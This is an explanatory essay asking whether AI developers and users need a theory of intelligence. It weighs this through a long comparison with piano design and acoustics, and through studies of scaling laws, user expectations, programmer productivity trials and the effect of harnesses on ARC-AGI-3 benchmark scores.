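# Does Building or Improving AI Require a Theory of Intelligence?

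## What is the dispute about, and what would count as a theory of intelligence?

A theory of intelligence is an explicit account of what intelligence is and what produces it, general enough to predict how a system not yet built would behave. Physicists have theories this general about heat and motion, and engineers use them to design engines and wings. No theory of intelligence is as widely accepted, yet companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software and prove theorems. People disagree about whether AI developers need such a theory. Some think these results show that a theory would be helpful but isn't necessary. Others think developers can build AI systems without one but may need one to improve them.

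The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the case for theory in *Without a theory of intelligence*, an August 2026 essay on his blog The Technium. Much of the essay lists what he says nobody knows: the smallest thing that will produce intelligence, whether brains and machines share some ingredient, how to measure intelligence, whether it is one quantity or several, how to get more of it, and how much energy it takes. The brain runs on about 25 watts, which suggests to Kelly that the giant computing centres now under construction may be a passing phase.

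Kelly expects a theory to be useful mostly to engineers. Builders would know before a $100 million training run whether their approach was close to the best possible. They would know whether today's language models get 1 percent or 90 percent of what is physically possible out of a graphics processor, the chip that does most of the computing in AI. They could use the theory to configure an artificial mind for a given task, as engineers use thermodynamics to design an engine. Kelly believes that the makers of steam engines lost decades because they had no theory of heat. He also thinks there is a good chance that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on the values their makers intend, will require a theory. Some of his hopes have little to do with building AI. For example, psychiatrists might one day diagnose a failed mental function instead of naming a cluster of symptoms. He admits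 that there may be no general theory, because intelligence could turn out to be as messy as life.

Dan Shipper, in *Where Explanations End* (2025), draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He says that for decades researchers behaved like Socrates, who would not let the teacher Protagoras claim to teach excellence until he could define it. Then, in his account, a small group stopped looking for a theory, trained neural networks on vast amounts of data, and got real machine intelligence. He had made a similar argument in Every's *Against Explanations*, where he described language models as learning to make reasonable predictions without needing explanations. Shipper gives the history in a few sentences and offers no evidence for it, so it needs checking. Even if he is right, it would follow only that people can train a system to be intelligent without defining intelligence, not that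 they can predict what the system will do.

### How a model comes about

Shipper's essay turns into a short story that gives a fair picture of how training works. Protagoras, now blind, wants a circle of blind orphans to tell true silver from false. Each child touches one part of a coin and sings the note its feel suggests. He tells each one only whether the note was too high or too low, and they start again. No child ever learns what silver is, but after enough rounds their chord for a false coin sounds different from their chord for a true one.

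A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training automatically adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. The trained network is called a model, and its parameters determine how it behaves.

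The loss is the number that measures the error. In the usual method for training a language model, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and if it gave probability *p* to the word that did come next, the loss for that word is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A program averages the loss over many words, works out which way to move each parameter to lower the average, moves them all a little, and repeats. In later stages of training, the program often raises a reward, a score for good answers, instead of lowering an error. The Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, estimates that training a modern language model takes on the order of ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million.

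Nowhere in this loop does anyone have to write down what intelligence is, and that is the plain technical basis for Shipper's view.

AI developers usually test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that specialists with doctorates wrote, reviewed and rewrote in several rounds. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic and co-inventor of the diffusion models that generate images, cited it in a talk at MIT, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (2025). He said that models scored at roughly the level of random guessing in 2023 and took about two and a half years to do decisively better than PhD students in the relevant fields.

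When a listener in that talk asked what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, Sohl-Dickstein called it "almost an irrelevant question" and compared it to the development of flying machines. One year a machine glides 100 metres and crashes, and the next year one glides 180. Later machines stay up for almost a minute, then for five minutes without steering, then for nearly an hour under control. People could argue at length about which of these machines was the first to fly, but that argument looks silly today, and he expects arguments about AGI to look silly eventually too.

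The argument from flight is a good one as far as recognising progress goes. Its weakness is that everyone agreed that flying farther and longer was better, whereas for intelligence somebody has to choose the benchmark tasks, and that choice already rests on some idea of what matters. Another listener raised a similar worry, asking whether high scores might fail to match what people care about. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that he could not rule this out entirely, but replied that progress shows up on many benchmarks at once, and that anyone who insists something is missing but cannot measure it has a heavy burden of proof.

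John Vastola heard Sohl-Dickstein give the same talk at Harvard and partly agreed. In *What is intelligence?* (2025), he writes that the Wright brothers never needed a precise definition of flying, and that one would probably not have helped them. He still wants a working definition of intelligence because it helps separate the questions people can act on from the ones they can only debate. He starts with the physicist Max Tegmark's phrase "ability to accomplish complex goals" and adds constraints. He imagines a book that lists the best response to every possible situation. He thinks such a book would count as intelligent, but it would not fit inside the observable universe even if each page were written on a single atom. Real minds have to reach their goals with limited space, energy and information.

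Both men are talking about the definition of flying. Whether the Wrights needed to know anything about what holds a wing up is a separate question, and much of the dispute over theory comes from confusing the two.

### What people mean by "theory"

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, told the journalist Karen Emslie for an article in Communications of the ACM that AI needs several theories. A definitional theory would specify what it means for a system to be intelligent. A design and engineering theory would cover which architectures and mechanisms can produce such a system. A survival or robustness theory would explain how an intelligent system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world. Dietterich thought that researchers had some definitional and design theories but no theory of robustness.

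The flight comparison is, at most, evidence against the need for a definition of intelligence. Kelly asks for both a metric, which is a matter of definition, and a formula for getting more intelligence, which is a matter of design.

Robustness is the least familiar item on Dietterich's list. In his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he distinguished known unknowns, which a system can reason about explicitly, from unknown unknowns, which its models leave out. A self-driving car may estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step off the kerb but have no representation of a sofa falling off a lorry. Engineers speak of distribution shift when the cases a system meets in use differ from those in its training and testing. The computer scientist Patrick Winston told an old story about this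 on an MIT panel, *The Road to Intelligence* (2014). A system seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs, until somebody noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on a dark morning and all the others on a sunny afternoon, so the system was detecting light. The story may be partly legend, but it shows how a system can score well by learning the wrong regularity.

People also use "theory" for what are better called empirical laws, which are regularities fitted to measurements. An empirical law gives predictions within a range but doesn't explain why it holds. AI's best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, the amount of its training data and the computing used to train it. They are power laws. In the simplest form, the loss falls as *N*^(−α), where *N* is, say, the number of parameters and α is a constant fitted to the data. If α were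 0.1 (a made-up value), every tenfold increase in *N* would cut the loss by about a fifth. Researchers found these laws first, and as Ganguli notes, a theoretical explanation of the data-scaling law for language models came only recently.

Kelly's strongest claim is that without a theory "we can never predict what AI will do". This is wrong if "predict" means any prediction at all, because a builder can fit a scaling law to smaller models and use the curve to predict a larger model's loss before training it. But the builder cannot use the curve to predict which particular tasks the larger model will manage, or what would happen under a different recipe, so Kelly may be right about the predictions that people most want.

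Astronomy went through something similar. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, a piece in The Transmitter, recounts how Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets for a thousand years by stacking circles upon circles, and claims that Newton barely improved on their accuracy. That understates the progress made before Newton, since Kepler's tables were already far more accurate than the old ones. The article's stronger point is that Newton's one law covered the orbits, falling apples and the tides, and nobody could have derived the tides from Ptolemy's circles.

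A theory of learning has a narrower subject. It explains how and when a training procedure finds a good solution. For example, it might explain why training doesn't get stuck. If the loss is a hilly landscape and training is a ball rolling downhill, the ball should end up in some high valley, which would mean a poor model. Ganguli gives an answer from the physics of complex systems. At the floor of a valley, every direction leads up. A model with a billion parameters has a billion directions, and they are extremely unlikely to all lead up unless the ball is already near the bottom of the landscape, so elsewhere there is nearly always a way down. Ganguli offers this as an intuition that may explain much of why training works.

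More recent work covers more realistic networks. According to *How AI learns*, from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, earlier tools could handle only networks too simple to matter for modern applications, and a group including Francesco Camilli combined two branches of mathematical physics to describe learning in deep networks. Understanding all of this would not be enough to say what intelligence is, or whether a network that has learned its data well will behave sensibly outside that data.

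Mechanistic interpretability studies the insides of a trained model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field aims to understand neural networks through causal explanations, and they define its explanations as being about the model itself. This is closer to dissecting an animal than to having a theory of life. A researcher who works out how one model does addition still has to check whether the next model does it the same way.

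### Necessary for whom, and for what?

The MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who chaired the panel on which Winston spoke, asked whether understanding intelligence means having a theory of it, or whether it is enough for "some hackers" to get deep networks working without understanding what is going on. Winston answered that a model can impress as engineering or because it helps people understand the problem. He called that autumn's announcements from Google and Stanford amazing engineering, but in some respects he found the systems' mistakes more interesting, because people could learn from them what made the problem hard.

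In early 2026, an interviewer from Poggio Lab asked Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, why anyone should bother with theory if scaling and clever engineering keep producing better results. He gave memory as an example. Some people had expected that a model with a long enough context window (the stretch of text it can take into account at once) would not need a separate long-term memory. Windows have since grown to about the length of *The Lord of the Rings*, but models still do worse when a long exchange fills up with abandoned plans, because they don't forget. He takes this as a sign that researchers are missing some understanding as well as some engineering. He may be right, but the example shows only that one kind of scaling fell short, and engineers might still get around the problem by trial and error.

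Whether success without a theory would count against theory depends on what someone claimed about theory's role. People may use a finished system, build one by a known recipe, or change the recipe to get a better one, and in each case they may also want to predict failures. The claim that theory is *necessary* for any one of these activities is very strong, because a single person who manages the activity without theory would refute it.

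To call theory *useful* is to claim that it saves resources. The physicist Adriano Barra complained to Communications of the ACM that designers pick a number of neurons for the first layer of a network, guess at the size of the next, and keep adjusting until the network works. He considers this grossly inefficient and thinks a theory would save a lot of electricity. He assumes that the network does work in the end. In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that insight into how AI methods work is more valuable in the long run than a small gain on a benchmark, but added that the insight often comes as a clear informal explanation and need not be a theorem.

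A theory can also be merely *desirable*, because people would like to know what minds are even if knowing didn't improve any machine. Kelly's hope that a theory might separate intelligence from consciousness is mostly of this kind.

Sohl-Dickstein, for example, gives different answers to different versions of the question. In the talk in which he dismissed the definition of AGI, he also said that whole careers spent hand-designing features for image classifiers had lost their relevance once researchers scaled up data, computing and models. This comes close to saying that building AI doesn't require a theory of intelligence. But when a listener later asked what neuroscientists should do now, he urged them to study the models, because good outcomes become more likely the better people understand the technology. These answers are consistent, because a builder can test a method, see that it failed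 and try another, while someone who wants to avoid a bad outcome needs to know about cases that nobody has tested yet.

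## What does the comparison with playing and designing a piano show?

People play pianos without knowing any acoustics, but someone who wants to build a better piano may need some. If AI is similar, it could have many successful users and still need a theory before anyone can improve it much. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A pianist can play well without knowing acoustics.
2. Someone who designs a better piano needs to know acoustics.
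3. People who use AI systems are like pianists.
4. People who improve AI systems are like piano designers.
5. So people who improve AI systems need a theory of intelligence.

The argument has no obvious author, though several writers have used parts of it. *Pick up the guitar* (2026), a post on the blog A Learning Day, compares first using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to picking up a guitar. It hurts a little and sounds wrong, but with daily practice the player gets twice as good every week. The blogger heard this from a friend, who credited the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw. Another blogger, jakesimonds (2026), took a similar comparison from Geoffrey Huntley's talk *The future belongs to people who can just do things*, and added that people can practise on cheaper models, just as they can practise scales on any old piano. Both bloggers discuss practice, and neither mentions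 designers. *Measure Up*, an essay from Hyperdimensional, discusses both instrument builders and players, with AI as the new instrument. It credits the stronger pianos of Beethoven's day to uncoordinated craft and growing industrial capacity, and makes no claim about theory. Kelly claims that designers need theory, but his example is the steam engine.

The first premise is hard to deny, since pianists can play well even if they know nothing about acoustics or have false beliefs about it. Some teachers, for example, believe that a beautiful tone depends on a special way of pressing the key. But by the time the hammer hits the string, it has separated from the mechanism attached to the key, so for a single note only its speed matters. That speed sets loudness and brightness together. The *Introduction* to a set of 1990 lectures on piano acoustics, put online by the Stockholm technical university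 KTH, explains why. The hammer's felt stiffens as it is squeezed, so a harder blow sends a sharper pulse along the string and brings out more of the high overtones.

In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described this as the difference between knowing how and knowing that. He argued against the idea that to do something intelligently, a person must first consider a rule and then apply it. Considering a rule is itself something people can do well or badly. If doing it well meant first considering another rule, and so on, nobody could ever begin. So some skill must come before any theory of it. Ryle pointed out that people could spot a bad argument before Aristotle wrote down the rules of logic.

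Ryle's argument can also apply to piano makers. A maker may know how to make a good piano without being able to explain it, which gives us reason to doubt the second premise. But Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that doesn't quite match the one between craft and theory. A string maker with a notebook of thicknesses that suit each note knows many facts. Even Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, could agree that the notebook lacks an explanation of why those thicknesses work. That explanation would let the string maker work out the right thickness for a piano that nobody has built.

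### What the string formula does for a designer

The best case for the second premise is the formula for the pitch of a stretched string:

f = (1/2L) √(T/μ)

Here *f* is the fundamental frequency, the number of vibrations per second that listeners hear as pitch. *L* is the string's length, *T* its tension and μ its mass per unit length. A pulse travels along the string at a speed of √(T/μ) and covers 2*L* in one round trip, so dividing the speed by 2*L* gives the number of round trips per second. For the A above middle C, that number is 440.

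The notes of a modern piano run from 27.5 to 4,186 vibrations per second, a ratio of 152. The sounding part of the highest string is only about 5 cm long, whatever the piano's size, according to Piano Price Point's buyers' guide *piano sizes what should i buy*. If every string were made of the same wire at the same tension, pitch would depend only on length, and the lowest string would have to be 152 times as long as the highest, or 7.6 m. In *The Invention and Evolution of the Piano*, the physicist Nicholas Giordano (2016) started from the proportions of the earliest surviving pianos and got an instrument more than 5 m long. Makers save some space by lengthening the strings by a factor of 1.88 to 1.94 per octave instead of 2, according to HyperPhysics. Over seven and a quarter octaves, this shortens the lowest string from 7.6 m to between 4.9 and 6.1 m, which is still far too long.

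The formula leaves only the tension and the mass per unit length to change. Cutting the string from 7.6 m to 2 m makes it 3.8 times shorter, so to keep the same pitch the maker must either divide the tension by 3.8², about 14, or multiply the mass per unit length by 14. Lowering the tension won't work, according to lecture notes from TU Darmstadt, because the slack string would sound "wimpy". A plain steel wire with 14 times the mass is 3.8 times as thick, so the 0.8 mm wire of the highest notes would become 3 mm wire in the bass. Giordano says that plain steel thicker than about 1.2 mm gives an unpleasant tone.

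The problem is stiffness. A perfectly flexible string vibrates at its fundamental frequency and at exactly two, three and four times that frequency, and the ear hears these together as one clear note. Real wire resists bending, which makes the higher overtones sharp. KTH gives typical frequency ratios of 1 : 2.001 : 3.005 : 4.012. Musicians like a deviation this small because it makes the note sound alive, but a much larger one spoils the note.

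Makers got around this by winding copper wire around a thin steel core. The core is about 1 mm thick, and the copper wire is 0.5 mm to a little over 1 mm thick. By a rough calculation, a 1 mm core wound with 1 mm copper wire has about 13 times the mass per unit length of the 0.8 mm treble wire but bends almost as easily as the core alone.

Kelly says that the theory of heat showed engineers which hardware problems were worth solving, and the string formula can do the same for a piano designer. Anyone who knows the formula and how stiffness affects the tone can see that a short piano needs heavy but flexible bass strings. But a maker could also arrive at wound strings by trial and error, and the history suggests that makers did.

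### Did the acoustics come before the better pianos?

Marin Mersenne published the laws behind the string formula in 1636, decades before the keyboard maker Bartolomeo Cristofori built the first piano around 1700 (KTH gives 1709). Giordano reports that the strings in Cristofori's surviving pianos roughly double in length with each octave down, as the formula requires. This doesn't show that Cristofori used the formula, because any harpsichord maker could discover by ear that half a string sounds an octave higher. Giordano thinks that Cristofori probably copied another feature, the pair of strings for each note, from Italian harpsichords. Piano makers have used several strings per note ever since, but the physicist Gabriel Weinreich explained only in 1977 how the strings affect one another through the bridge, the wooden bar that carries their vibrations to the soundboard.

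Wound strings, the best textbook example of acoustics in piano design, are an even more striking case because the people who developed them couldn't calculate their tension. KTH's *Strings*, another page from the 1990 lectures, quotes a 1927 supplement to Wolfenden's well-known book on piano design. Wolfenden had enquired in several countries and found that, after some two centuries of wound strings, nobody in the trade could calculate, even approximately, the tension of one tuned to a given pitch. Designers had to measure it.

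Part of the reason may be that the science was hard to obtain and tedious to use. The publisher of *Theory and Practice of Pianoforte Building* called mechanics and acoustics essential for designing a set of strings, and said students had previously been unable to obtain this kind of technical knowledge. Those who did obtain it had to do a long calculation by hand for each of the 88 notes.

Most of the other big changes came from demand and better materials. Concert halls grew and audiences wanted more volume, as the Acoustical Society of America recounts. Metallurgists were also making stronger iron wire, which had many uses besides pianos. According to Giordano, the tension of a single string rose from about 150 newtons in 1770 to 600 in the late 1850s. Four times the tension allows a string four times as heavy at the same length and pitch, and a heavy, tight string can be struck harder.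 With more than 200 such strings, the total pull exceeds ten tonnes, more than a wooden case could bear. Around 1825 the American maker Alphaeus Babcock introduced a full iron plate to take the strain. Other makers objected that iron would make the tone metallic.

In 1821 the Paris maker Erard invented the mechanism that lets a grand piano repeat a note quickly. Another Paris maker, Pape, first tried felt hammers in 1826. In the 1850s the Steinway family began to cross the bass strings over the others so that both sets could be longer. KTH traces the scientific study of piano acoustics to the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. The modern piano was nearly complete by the time he published his major book on sound in the early 1860s.

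There are two possible exceptions. In the late eighteenth century, English makers began to give the bass strings a separate bridge. *Early English Grand Pianos* reports that one of the two nineteenth-century accounts of this invention links it to equal tension across the strings and a reasoned choice of where the hammer should strike. If that account is right, someone was designing from acoustic principles quite early. The idea must have persuaded few other piano makers, because equal tension wasn't widely accepted as a principle until the late nineteenth century.

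The other candidate involves Helmholtz himself. In his May 1872 patent, *Improvement in duplex agraffe scales for piano-fortes*, C. F. Theodor Steinway described a way to use the short end of the string beyond its main sounding part. He set its length as a fraction of the main part, so that it would vibrate in sympathy and enrich the tone. In the newsletter Higher Class, *the sound that built the room* says that the patent drew directly on Steinway's friendship with Helmholtz. The dates fit, and Helmholtz had a Steinway grand built in 1871, so this is a plausible case of theory guiding design. But it isn't proven, because a friendship doesn't show where a particular idea came from, and makers had long known about simple fractions of a string.

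A much clearer case comes from Harold Conklin, who became director of piano research at the American maker Baldwin. His *Piano design factors* (1990) mostly describes how design affects tone, but it also recounts how he noticed, while fitting a new string, that it sounded better when tuned to the wrong pitch. After some study he found the reason. A string swings from side to side and also carries waves of compression along its length. The lowest frequency of these waves is normally about 12 to 20 times that of the side-to-side vibration, and the note sounds best when the two blend.

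Physicists had known about these lengthwise vibrations since at least 1877, when Lord Rayleigh described them. Conklin worked out what a designer should do about them, and sought a patent for the technique in 1967. A tuner can't change their frequency by turning the tuning pin, but a designer can change it by altering the string's length or the weight of its copper winding relative to its core. To show how much this matters, Conklin played "Yankee Doodle" on a set of strings that a tuner would have said were all at the same pitch. He wrote that he would no longer consider designing a piano without the technique. He found the effect by accident and by ear, but he needed acoustics to make it usable on every string.

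In other cases, the theory came first. In small pianos the bass strings are short and stiff, so the low notes sound poor. In *Piano bass strings with reduced inharmonicity*, Jean-Pierre Dalmont (2021) used theory and experiments to develop a solution first studied in computer simulations.

The second premise is therefore false if "needs" means that nobody can improve a piano without acoustics, because most of the improvements came before anyone could explain them. Acoustics did help designers, but only later and with particular problems.

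One possible objection is that the theory arrived just as people stopped wanting new piano designs. The design has changed little for almost 150 years, and Giordano notes that nobody has seriously explored carbon-fibre strings and soundboards, perhaps because musicians and makers resist change. This objection seems right to me. The dates show that makers could get a long way without theory, but not how much further they might have gone with it.

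Designers still work with an incomplete theory. According to KTH's 1990 *Introduction*, physicists couldn't yet describe in detail how the hammer meets the string, how the string drives the soundboard or how the soundboard moves the air in a real piano. Listeners decide whether the result is good, and nobody knew much about how a sound's measurable properties relate to what people hear. Keane (2004), for example, says the ear seems to expect overtones about as sharp as those of a full-sized grand, but he can't say whether people learn this expectation or are born with it.

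The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because the string formula covers only one component of a piano. A theory of intelligence would be more like a complete account of what makes an instrument sound good, which would let a designer predict a piano's tone before it was built. Piano designers have never had such an account. Even if they needed the string formula, the comparison would only suggest that people who improve AI need good theories of some parts of the process, such as how training finds a solution.

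### Tuners, technicians and copyists

The argument covers only players and designers, but many people who work on pianos are neither. A tuner, for example, sets the tension of each string. In theory, each note's frequency should be about 1.05946 times that of the note below, so that twelve steps double it. But real strings are stiff, which makes a note's first overtone slightly more than double its fundamental. KTH gives the ratio as 2.001, so a tuner who wants the upper note of an octave to match the lower note's first overtone must widen the octave by just under a hundredth of a semitone. Tuners can hear the mismatch and remove it without knowing that stiffness causes it.

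A technician who replaces a broken bass string can measure the old one and order another like it. If the old string is missing, the technician can guess its dimensions from the neighbouring strings or calculate them, and KTH reports that many technicians now know the equations.

A copyist measures a successful piano and builds another to the same dimensions. This takes great skill, since wood and felt vary from sample to sample, but no knowledge of acoustics. Copying becomes difficult when the design or materials have to change. If a customer wants a smaller piano with a bass string half as long, the new string needs four times the mass per unit length to sound the same note at the same tension, and the original piano has no such string to copy. KTH also warned that suitable wood and felt were becoming scarce and that makers might have to find substitutes. A copyist would then have to experiment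 or find out what the old materials did.

AI has similar roles. Someone who gives a finished model a little extra training for a new task does work like a piano technician's, and a company that trains a model by a published recipe is like a copyist. The copyist is a builder, and the designer is an improver. But a designer can also improve a piano by changing one thing, listening to the result and keeping the change if it sounds better, as Pape presumably did with felt. Piano designers have worked both from theory and by trial and error, so comparing AI improvers to them doesn't settle whether improvers need theory.

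### Where a model differs from a piano

A piano designer chooses the length, thickness and tension of some 230 strings. The string formula is useful because it relates quantities that the designer directly controls. An AI developer controls the parameters only indirectly, through the layout of the network, its data and its training procedure. Developers therefore don't have to set each parameter themselves, but precise changes are harder. A developer who wants to remove one bad habit can't look up the parameter responsible, the way a piano designer can look up a string. A useful theory would have to connect the choices developers make before training with the model's behaviour afterwards.

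Conklin ran into a small version of this problem. Even after he understood the lengthwise vibrations, he couldn't tune them reliably, because the results from traditional winding machines varied with the operator and even from one string to the next. He had to design a new machine before he could make much use of what he knew in production. AI developers might likewise have a theory of exactly what matters inside a model, but it might not help much until they can control it.

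The other major difference is that a piano sounds a note only when somebody presses a key, while an AI agent, a model set up to carry out a task in many steps, chooses each step itself. A technician can test all 88 keys before a concert, but an agent may meet situations that nobody thought to test. This weakens the comparison between users and pianists. A pianist can safely ignore acoustics partly because they choose every note and hear a wrong one at once, whereas someone who hands a long task to an agent doesn't choose each step or notice each mistake immediately.

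Piano makers could learn by trial and error because a mistake usually led to nothing worse than an ugly note or a lost sale. If a single failure of an AI system could do serious harm, its developers, unlike piano makers, have that risk as a reason to want a theory.

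## What does a user of an AI system need to know about how it works?

People who use AI systems often notice mistakes late or never, so they may need to know more than pianists do, but that doesn't mean they need a theory. Suppose an accountant asks a language model to summarise a contract. She needs some operating skill, such as knowing to paste in the contract instead of describing it. She also needs to know where the model fails, perhaps that it summarises clauses well but makes mistakes when it adds up the payments. She could do her job without knowing why it adds badly, just as drivers can know that roads are slippery in the first rain after a dry spell without knowing why.

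Users plainly need no theory to get useful work out of a model. It's much less clear that they know where their systems fail. If they don't, a theory might be one way to find out.

### Do users know where a model fails?

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran an experiment on management consultants with a model from before 2025. The consultants did better with AI on some tasks, but worse on a task the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what a model can and can't do, which doesn't match the boundary between what people find easy and hard. Results on the task beyond the frontier were worse because enough consultants didn't realize they would do better without the model.

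Nobody can try a model on every question, so people see a few answers and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how these guesses can make a better model worse in practice. For example, one model might answer every arithmetic question correctly but be unable to do anything else, while a stronger model can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who notices the weaker model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If the same user sees the stronger model do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

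To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The respondents then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, it was more often because of a wrong answer than a right one.

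The researchers trained a small language model to predict these changes of mind, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight other models. If a person gives probability *b* to a correct answer, the score is *b* when the answer is correct and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where α is how many times more a wrong answer matters than a correct one. The researchers scaled the scores so that perfect foresight would score 1. If a correct answer benefits the user by 1 and a wrong answer harms them by α, relying on the model is worthwhile only when *b* is at least α(1 − *b*), or equivalently, at least α/(1 + α). The user therefore needs to be 50 percent confident when α is 1, and 99 percent confident when α is 99, as might suit medical advice.

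GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 percent threshold, 0.569, and the worst at 99 percent, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence. The evidence that GPT-4 did worst at 99 percent is thin, because the best score there was only 0.392 and the study used 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is more informative that all eight scores were low. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. By a rough calculation, people gave each model a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. Llama-2 calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got a line of plain arithmetic wrong. It also gave the right position for a player in one football puzzle and the wrong one in an almost identical puzzle.

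These models are now old, and the respondents saw only one answer without knowing which model produced it. People who use a model every day would probably do better.

### Do users know whether a model is helping?

Experienced users can still be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, 246 in all, and a simulated coin flip settled whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers compared the times with

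S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time. The programmers forecast a saving of 24 percent. Afterwards they thought they had saved 20 percent. In fact they had taken 19 percent longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and really needed 119.

The programmers were free to ignore the AI even on tasks where they could use it. Someone who knew exactly when it would slow them down could have avoided the slowdown by not using it then. Some said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but those who hadn't were about as slow.

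A lack of operating skill doesn't seem to explain the result either. Only 44 percent of the developers had previously used Cursor, the code editor most of them worked in, but those who had used it lost about as much time as the rest. The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, both with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues found that with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for taking less time.

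The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR (2026) has published results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR calls this very weak evidence for the size of the change. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The real saving is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

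Those programmers evidently believed they knew where AI helped, and there is some evidence that they were right. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The data are noisy, so this is only a hint that users can learn which tasks suit a model while remaining unsure how much time it saves them.

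A programmer's own time may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding studies, reports that the analytics company Faros AI has tracked 22,000 developers through the records of the software they use. Individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and failures per batch of changes all grew several times faster. The figures come from a vendor and don't prove that AI caused these problems. If it did, colleagues would have had to deal with many of them, and the person using the AI would have been unlikely to notice.

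### When does using a system become improving it?

Becker and colleagues thought that better prompting, better software around the model, or fine-tuning might have turned the slowdown they measured into a speed-up. All three lie somewhere between using a system and building one.

Prompting means wording the request, and it doesn't change the model. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow set of examples, such as the code of a single project. It changes the model's parameters, though usually only slightly. The person who does it can follow a recipe and test the result without knowing what any of the parameters does.

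A harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts, is harder to classify. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can make a very large difference. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives the results for OpenAI's new flagship model with two different harnesses.

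The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the game record when it gets too long. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

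| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

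Reasoning effort made hardly any difference on the Provider Adapter but a large one on the Standard harness, where more effort didn't always raise the score. A user who turned the setting up from "none" to "low" on that harness, expecting better results, would have halved Astra's score. ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

OpenAI had already looked into the effect of the harness in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. But OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available. When its engineers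 kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed. The company also has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

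The designer of a harness is better described as altering the instrument than as playing it, and so counts as an improver. A pianist makes new choices in each performance, whereas a harness designer makes choices once for everybody who uses the system afterwards. People who use ChatGPT get a model and a harness together, so to them a better harness means a better ChatGPT. If the instrument were the model alone, the designer would be playing it, since Astra's parameters were the same in every run.

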